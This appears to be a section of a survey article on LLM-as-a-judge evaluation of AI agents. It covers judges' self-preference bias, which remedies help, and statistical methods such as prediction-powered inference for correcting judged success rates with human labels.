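In other tasks, self-preference often appears when the judge reads the tested model's own words, which fits the argument about style. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) had visual judges score image captions, and every judge favoured its own, although GPT-4o did so only slightly. Seeing the images did not prevent this bias because the judges were scoring text that models had written. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), four judges graded conversations in which agents handled customer complaints. Each judge favoured its own model family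 most, with the strongest effect for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B and a much weaker one for GPT-5.

*GAUGE* measured the same bias at 0.75 points on a seven-point scale in tau2-bench conversations. Its four judges still ranked 25 agent configurations much as the benchmark's own scoring did, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.94, but most of those agents differed widely in ability. When two agents' true success rates were less than 10 percentage points apart, the main judge, Claude Opus 4.8, preferred the worse one in 31% of pairs. Self-preference could easily change the result of such close comparisons.

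*APEX-Agents* (2026) relies partly on a similar defence against self-preference. Gemini 3 Flash is both its judge and one of the agents on its leaderboard. The judge sees the agent's output and a log of the agent's changes, but not the trajectory, and marks each criterion separately. The output, such as a message or an edited spreadsheet, is still the agent's own work, so most of the protection must come from the well-defined criteria.

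A judge might favour its own generated pages even when it sees them as screenshots or recordings, because the tested model chose the layout and colours and wrote the text and code. Self-preference is one possible reason why the Gemini judge in ArtifactsBench ranked itself higher than the Qwen judge ranked it.

*PaperVoyager* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes a small comparison of model and human scores. In its benchmark, models turn research papers into interactive web pages, and the grader uses Gemini for part of the score. For one optics task, Claude and two people who didn't know which system had made each page also scored the pages from six systems. On average, the original grader scored the pages 7.2 points higher than the people did, and Claude scored them 6.1 points lower. The original grader ranked the systems in the same order as the people, while Claude swapped two that were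 adjacent in the ranking.

The original grader scored the page by Gemini 3 Pro, one of the six systems, 6.3 points above the human score. It scored the other five systems' pages an average of 7.4 points above the human scores, so there is no sign that it favoured Gemini. But one page per system is too few to detect a self-preference of a few points. None of the six systems was a Claude model, so the test could not show whether Claude favours its own models' pages.

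WebCraftBench's change of judge is a larger but less direct check on self-preference, covering 17 models and 369 requests. Three of the models and the main judge were from Anthropic, and none of the models were from Google, so Gemini 3.7 Flash can serve as an unrelated judge. It ranked 130 of the 136 pairs of models in the same order as the main judge. If the main judge strongly preferred Anthropic's pages, the two would probably have disagreed on more pairs. The main judge could still prefer those pages by a few points, and both judges worked from the same record of Claude operating the pages. There still seems to be no large test of generated pages that, like PRIMEAPE, includes human votes as well as related and unrelated judges.

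### Which remedies help

Soumik tested several remedies on two sets of written answers. One was 400 pairs from MT-Bench. The other was 200 pairs from LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better but the other has superficial appeal. The table gives the average change in agreement with the labels over five judges, in percentage points, with the range in brackets:

| Remedy | MT-Bench | LLMBar |
|---|---|---|
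| Judge in both orders, call a tie if the verdicts differ | +2.1 (+0.7 to +4.7) | −6.1 (−11.1 to −1.5) |
| Score five criteria first | +1.0 (−1.0 to +2.2) | −1.4 (−8.0 to +2.0) |
| Reason step by step first | +2.2 (+0.2 to +7.2) | +4.6 (0.0 to +13.0) |
| All three together | +4.7 (−0.5 to +11.5) | −4.6 (−13.0 to +4.0) |

Step-by-step reasoning was the only remedy that never reduced agreement. Most of the benefit went to Claude Sonnet 4, whose agreement rose by 7.2 points on MT-Bench and 13.0 on LLMBar. On MT-Bench, changes of less than about 4 points could be due to chance. Swapping the order reduced agreement on LLMBar because every pair there has a winner, so each tie it created was an error.

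Swapping the order of the answers also leaves other biases in place, since a judge that prefers markdown will prefer it in either position. Swapping changed the style scores by no more than 0.06. Step-by-step reasoning lowered them from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4, so much of the bias remained. Better agreement doesn't prove that a particular bias has shrunk. Combining all three remedies raised Claude's agreement on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 69.5%, but its style score rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73.

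PRIMEAPE found less benefit from asking judges for reasons. Requiring judges to justify their verdicts raised agreement slightly when they assessed all five criteria in one call and lowered it slightly when each criterion had its own call. The rise disappeared once Mikhailov and colleagues left out the three judges that often gave no usable verdict. Most explanations of wrong verdicts supported the error rather than exposing it, since people who read only the explanation could identify the judge's verdict 87% of the time.

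Soumik recommends removing formatting before judging or telling the judge to ignore it. Removing formatting works for an agent's closing message, but on a web page it would remove part of what the judge has to assess. A benchmark can instead score appearance separately. The judge in *Vision-Guided Iterative Refinement for Frontend Code Generation* (2026) scores visual appeal from the rendered page alone and code quality from the code alone, so a polished appearance can raise the visual score without affecting the code score.

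Using several judges dilutes a bias that only one of them has. If one judge in three has a self-preference of 6 points, averaging the three reduces it to 2, but biases that all three share remain. In PRIMEAPE, a majority vote of the five best judges matched 68.2% of the human labels and a vote of all twelve matched 63.7%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro alone matched 68.8%. When one of the best five was wrong, each of the other four was also wrong 69% of the time on average, compared with 38% over all comparisons.

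A benchmark can also exclude judges related to the system under test. *Mind the Gap* (2026) evaluated an agent that maintains software documentation with a panel of three judges from other vendors. It ran a related judge separately and found no consistent favouritism. The related judge preferred the agent's repaired answers in 30 of 35 cases, compared with the panel's 25, but it also marked 164 of the agent's 1,121 statements incorrect, compared with the panel's 57.

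Excluding related judges is simple when there is only one system, but on a leaderboard it means that different judges grade different models, so the judges' strictness affects the ranking. If *Humanity's Sixth Sense* excluded related judges, GPT-6 Astra's average score would rise from 52.9% to 54.0%, because it alone would no longer be graded by GPT-5.6 Terra. This 1.1-point gain is about as large as any self-preference the study found. A leaderboard can reduce this problem by having every judge grade every model, estimating each judge's strictness from its scores for unrelated models, and adjusting the scores before excluding any judges.

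## How human labels correct a judged score

A few hundred human labels can show how often a judge accepts failures and rejects successes, and simple formulas then use those error rates to correct its score. Comparing judges with one another can't show the true success rate.

### From the true rate to the judged rate

Let $p$ be the true success rate, $s$ the share of successful runs that the judge passes, and $f$ the share of failed runs that it passes. The judge's passes come from both groups, so the success rate it reports is

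$$q = s\,p + f\,(1-p).$$

Take $s = 0.83$ and $f = 0.15$, which are close to the rates of the GPT-4o judge in AgentRewardBench:

| True success rate | Judged success rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.4% | 23% |
| 30% | 35.4% | 70% |
| 80% | 69.4% | 96% |

The same judge overstates the success rate of weak agents and understates that of strong ones, because weak agents produce more failures that it can wrongly pass and strong agents produce more successes that it can wrongly fail. The two errors cancel when the true success rate is $f/(f+1-s)$, which is about 47% here.

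Precision rises from 23% to 96% with the same judge, so a precision measured on one agent doesn't apply to an agent with a different success rate. The judge also shrinks the gap between agents. If it has the same $s$ and $f$ for both, a true gap of 10 points appears as $10 \times (s-f) = 6.8$ points.

### The correction

Solving the formula for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

After correction, a judged rate of 35.4% becomes $(0.354-0.15)/0.68 = 30\%$. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening, where a test misses some sick people and flags some healthy ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied it to LLM judges.

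The denominator $s-f$ measures how well the judge separates successes from failures. When it is zero, the judge passes both equally often and its score contains no information about $p$. When it is small, the division magnifies errors in $q$, $s$ and $f$. Wang and colleagues found that, among their 30 phone judges, the best predictor of how closely a judge's success rates matched the human ones was balanced accuracy, which equals $(1+s-f)/2$.

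### An example with 200 labels

Suppose an agent has made 1,200 runs. The judge grades them all, and people label a random 200, finding 60 successes and 140 failures. The judge passed 50 of the 60 successes and 21 of the 140 failures, so $s \approx 0.833$ and $f = 0.15$. The judge passed 354 of the other 1,000 runs, so the corrected success rate is $(0.354 - 0.15)/(0.833 - 0.15) = 0.204/0.683 \approx 29.9\%$.

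All three inputs are estimates. With $n$ judged runs, $m_1$ labelled successes and $m_0$ labelled failures, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\frac{1}{(s-f)^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{n} + \frac{p^2\,s(1-s)}{m_1} + \frac{(1-p)^2 f(1-f)}{m_0}\right].$$

The three terms in the brackets are 0.00023, 0.00021 and 0.00045. The standard error is therefore about 4.3 points and the 95% interval about ±8.5 points, or 21% to 38%. If $s$ and $f$ were known exactly, the interval would be ±4.3 points. Ignoring the judge's errors would give 35.4% ± 3.0 points, an interval that excludes 30%.

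Lee and colleagues add a few imaginary successes and failures to the counts, which makes the confidence interval more reliable in small samples. In their simulations with 1,000 judged items and 200 labels, the corrected interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time. The interval around the raw score almost never did, except at a few success rates where the judge's errors canceled out.

But the same 200 human labels can also estimate the pass rate without a judge. People marked 60 of the 200 runs as passes, which gives 30% ± 6.4 points. The corrected score is less precise, and its interval would still be ±7.3 points with unlimited judged runs.

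Lee and colleagues calculated when the correction is better than using human labels alone. If a judge is equally accurate on successes and failures, it must be right more than about 85% of the time, even with unlimited judged items and a true success rate of 50%. At 90% accuracy, the correction is better when the true success rate is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes met the condition for the correction to help, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

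### Prediction-powered inference

The plain correction uses the labelled runs only to measure the judge's errors, and ignores the direct evidence that 60 of the 200 succeeded. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and others introduced in 2023, starts from that evidence:

$$\hat p = h + \lambda\,(q_{\text{rest}} - q_{\text{lab}}).$$

Here $h$ is the human success rate on the labelled runs, $q_{\text{lab}}$ is the judge's pass rate on the same runs, and $q_{\text{rest}}$ is its pass rate on the unlabelled runs. If the judge passes a larger share of the unlabelled runs, the labelled sample was probably a little harder than average, so the estimate goes up. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the judge counts. The original method uses $\lambda = 1$, and a later version chooses the value that gives the narrowest confidence interval. For a useless judge that value is near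 zero, so the estimate stays close to $h$.

These are the results for the example:

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw score | 35.4% | ±3.0 points |
| Plain correction | 29.9% | ±8.5 points |
| Human labels only | 30.0% | ±6.4 points |
| Prediction-powered, $\lambda = 1$ | 29.9% | ±6.2 points |
| Prediction-powered, tuned $\lambda$ | 29.9% | ±5.1 points |

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples, prediction-powered inference is always more precise than the plain correction unless the judge is perfect. It also shows that for pass-or-fail verdicts, no standard method beats the tuned version of prediction-powered inference.

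They then tried the methods on real Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. For each pairing, they used 10% of the votes (41 to 49 votes) as the human labels, and GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 judged the rest. The 90% intervals for Claude's win rate were 76 to 96 percentage points wide with the plain correction, 35 to 44 with $\lambda = 1$, and 27 to 30 with tuning.

The 41 to 49 votes alone would give an interval only about 24 to 26 points wide, so the judges seem to have saved no labels here, even though the improvement looks large. For these pairings $s-f$ was only 0.14 to 0.46, so the judges' verdicts carried little information.

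### How many labels a judge saves

The saving depends on $\rho$, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives the number of human labels that would be equally precise without a judge:

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1-\rho^2\,(1-m/N)},$$

where people label $m$ of $N$ runs. In the example $\rho^2$ is 0.43, so the 200 labels do the work of about 311. When the judged runs vastly outnumber the labelled ones, the judge saves a share $\rho^2$ of the labels.

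For pass-or-fail verdicts,

$$\rho^2 = \frac{p(1-p)(s-f)^2}{q(1-q)},$$

so the saving depends on the agent as well as the judge. With $s = 0.83$ and $f = 0.15$, the judge saves at most 46% of the labels when the true rate is 50%, 42% at 30%, 35% at 80% and 15% at 5%. Online-Mind2Web shows how little may remain at the top of a leaderboard. If WebJudge with o4-mini had the same error rates on an agent that succeeds 97% of the time as it had on Operator, it would save only about 9% of the labels.

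Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a judge agrees with the true labels no more often than the tested model succeeds, no unbiased method can cut the number of true labels needed by more than half. In their experiments on MT-Bench and the question-answering benchmark MMLU, the possible reduction was less than half, and often far less, except when the strongest judges graded a much weaker model. Using the judge's probability for each answer instead of a yes-or-no verdict increased the reduction somewhat.

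The maximum saving in human labels is larger when judging is easier than doing the task, and it rises to three quarters if the judge makes half as many errors as the tested model. This may hold for a judge that can compare database changes with written criteria, but probably not for one that has to guess what people will find attractive. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 matched 68.34% of about 55,000 human votes between chatbots. If its errors were evenly balanced, using its judgments would reduce the number of human votes needed by only about 13%.

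Arawjo recommends using a judge only if $\rho^2$ is at least 0.4, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6, and dropping the judge if $\rho^2$ is below 0.2. Arawjo also recommends collecting at least 30 human labels for each system.

These checks are needed even when the agreement rate is high, because the raw scores still aren't safe to compare. In one of Arawjo's simulations, where the judge had a kappa of 0.81, a standard test found a difference between two equal systems about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

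### When the error rates change

The values of $s$ and $f$ depend on the runs as well as the judge. With o4-mini, WebJudge passed failed runs more than twice as often for Fara-7B as for Operator, although the human annotators also differed. New tasks can also change $f$ by changing the mix of failures. For example, a judge that passes every run in which the agent makes a forbidden booking change will have a higher $f$ on a benchmark with more requests that the agent must refuse.

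A new judge version or prompt also has new error rates, but the benchmark's builders can measure them without new labels by running the new judge on runs that people have already labelled. A new agent produces new runs, which do need new labels.

Correcting one agent's score with the judge's error rates on another agent can make a comparison less accurate than leaving both scores uncorrected. Suppose agents A and B both succeed on 30% of tasks, and the judge passes 83% of each agent's successes. It also passes 15% of A's failures and 25% of B's, perhaps because B writes more confident closing messages. The judged success rates are then 35.4% for A and 42.4% for B. Correcting both with the error rates measured on A gives 30.0% and 40.3%, so the false gap grows from 7 points to more than 10.

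Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this with real data. Mistral Large judged answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions with known answers. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with 95% intervals:

| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
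| Correction, shared error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Correction, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, the shared correction put the worse model ahead by 33 points, with high confidence. The judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones ($s-f$ was 0.09) but did better with Qwen's (0.38). Even prediction-powered inference overstated the difference between the models. With a judge this weak, that method relies mostly on the labelled answers, which may not have been representative.

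Fiedler recommends estimating $s-f$ for each system and checking whether the values differ. In biology they clearly did, which indicated that sharing error rates across systems was unsafe. In mathematics the interval for the difference included zero, yet the shared correction still produced a gap between two models that were practically tied. Failing to find a difference therefore doesn't show that sharing error rates is safe.

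Unlike prediction-powered inference, the plain correction can use labels from runs with a different success rate, but only if the judge's error rates are the same on the new tasks. Suppose the old labels come from runs with a 30% success rate, and the same agent succeeds on 60% of a new, easier set of tasks. If $s$ and $f$ stay at 0.83 and 0.15, the judge passes 55.8% of the new runs, and the plain correction recovers 60%. Prediction-powered inference with $\lambda = 1$ would subtract the old overstatement of 5.4 points and give 50.4%, so it needs labels from the runs being scored. Lee and colleagues prefer the plain correction for this reason.

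### Choosing what people check

The simplest safe way to choose runs for human labelling is to sample them at random. When comparing systems task by task, Arawjo advises labelling the same tasks for every system. Those labels should not be used to improve the judge's prompt, because the judge would then look more accurate on the labelled runs than on the rest.

People can save effort by checking more of the runs where the judge is likely to be wrong, provided that the calculation accounts for it. In the method of Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, each run has a probability $\pi$ of going to a person. Its contribution to the score is the judge's verdict, plus, if a person checks it,

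$$\frac{\text{human label} - \text{judge's verdict}}{\pi}.$$

If a run had a 20% chance of being checked by a person, and that person finds that the judge wrongly passed it, the correction is −5 instead of −1. The extra −4 accounts for similar errors in runs that nobody checked.

The best probability π of having a person check a run is proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error. For pass-or-fail verdicts, the expected squared error is the chance that the judge is wrong, so the best π is three times as high for a run with a 36% chance of error as for one with a 4% chance. Above a certain expected error, π reaches 1 and people check every run.

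Every run needs some chance of being checked by a person. Browser Use's human review on WebVoyager skipped every run that the judge had passed, so no weighting could have corrected the score for false passes. Similarly, when people judge the close pairs of web pages, they should also check a few clear pairs at random, in case the judge is confidently wrong about some of them.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also derive how much to check when nobody can predict where the judge errs. Let $c$ be the judge's cost per run divided by the human cost, $e$ the rate at which judge and human disagree, and $v = p(1-p)$. For $\lambda = 1$, the best share for people to label is

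$$\sqrt{c\,\frac{e}{v-e}}.$$

With a true success rate of 30% and the judge from the first table, $e$ is 0.156 and $v$ is 0.21. If a judge label costs a hundredth as much as a human label, people should label about 17% of the runs. When $e$ is close to $v$ or above it, it is best to use only human labels. This happens with the same judge when the agent succeeds only 5% of the time, though a tuned $\lambda$ would still save a few labels.

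In simulations, targeted checking helped most when some items were much harder to judge than others. In practice, the benchmark's builders first need labels to learn where the judge errs, and the judge's stated confidence may be a poor guide. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* instead trains a classifier to predict where judge and human will agree, and uses those predictions to filter the judge's verdicts.

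To rank systems, evaluators must choose which pairs to show people. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) derives a rule for this choice that minimises the total variance of all the systems' scores. A leaderboard may also choose new pairs based on earlier votes, which breaks the assumptions behind ordinary confidence intervals. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends prediction-powered inference to that case.

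### When people legitimately disagree

All these formulas treat the human label as correct. Lee and colleagues assume that raters agree or settle their differences by a fixed procedure, and note that otherwise the target may have to be a distribution of human judgments.

For preferences, one workable target is the share of votes that a system would win from randomly chosen raters. Each vote is a sample from the population, so prediction-powered inference can estimate that share without a right answer for each pair. Majority labels don't work for this target because they don't record how many raters disagreed.

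Disagreement among people also limits how many human votes a judge can replace. Suppose 70% of people prefer the first page in half of the pairs, and 70% prefer the second page in the other half. A judge that always picked the majority's choice would match 70% of votes, about the ceiling for the designers in *DesignPref*. Its $\rho^2$ would be 0.16, so it could replace at most 16% of the votes.

To estimate an average preference, 200 labels on 200 different pairs are usually more informative than five labels on each of 40 pairs. Some pairs still need labels from several raters to show how much raters disagree. The number of raters also matters, because if three people supply all 200 labels and one is unusually strict, collecting more labels from the same three won't remove that person's influence.

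Some disagreements are about the rules rather than taste, such as whether an agent that skipped a required check but did no harm has succeeded. Averaging the two answers would give a success rate that fits neither definition. Benchmark designers should choose one definition before labelling starts, or report a separate rate for each.

### What a benchmark should report

Arawjo cites a review in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics. Both Arawjo and Fiedler publish checklists for judged scores, and Wang and colleagues ask benchmarks to publish the judge's reliability next to the agents' results. Together with the problems found in individual benchmarks, their advice suggests reporting the following:

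- The judge's exact model version, settings and full prompt, the number of calls per item, and how the code handles split or unreadable verdicts.
- The evidence in each call, including which screenshots the judge saw, where the code cut long transcripts, and whether the judge received the agent's reasoning, a policy or a reference answer.
- The number of human labels for each system, how the builders chose those items, who the raters were, how often they agreed before discussion, and whether anyone used the same items to tune the judge.
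- The four counts of human and judge verdicts for each system, with intervals for $s$ and $f$. From these counts readers can calculate kappa, precision and their own correction.
- The raw score, the corrected score and the method of correction, with an interval that includes the uncertainty from the human labels. A claim that one system beats another needs an interval for the difference between them.

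If $s-f$ is low, or clearly differs between the systems, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of picking the method that gives the most favourable result.
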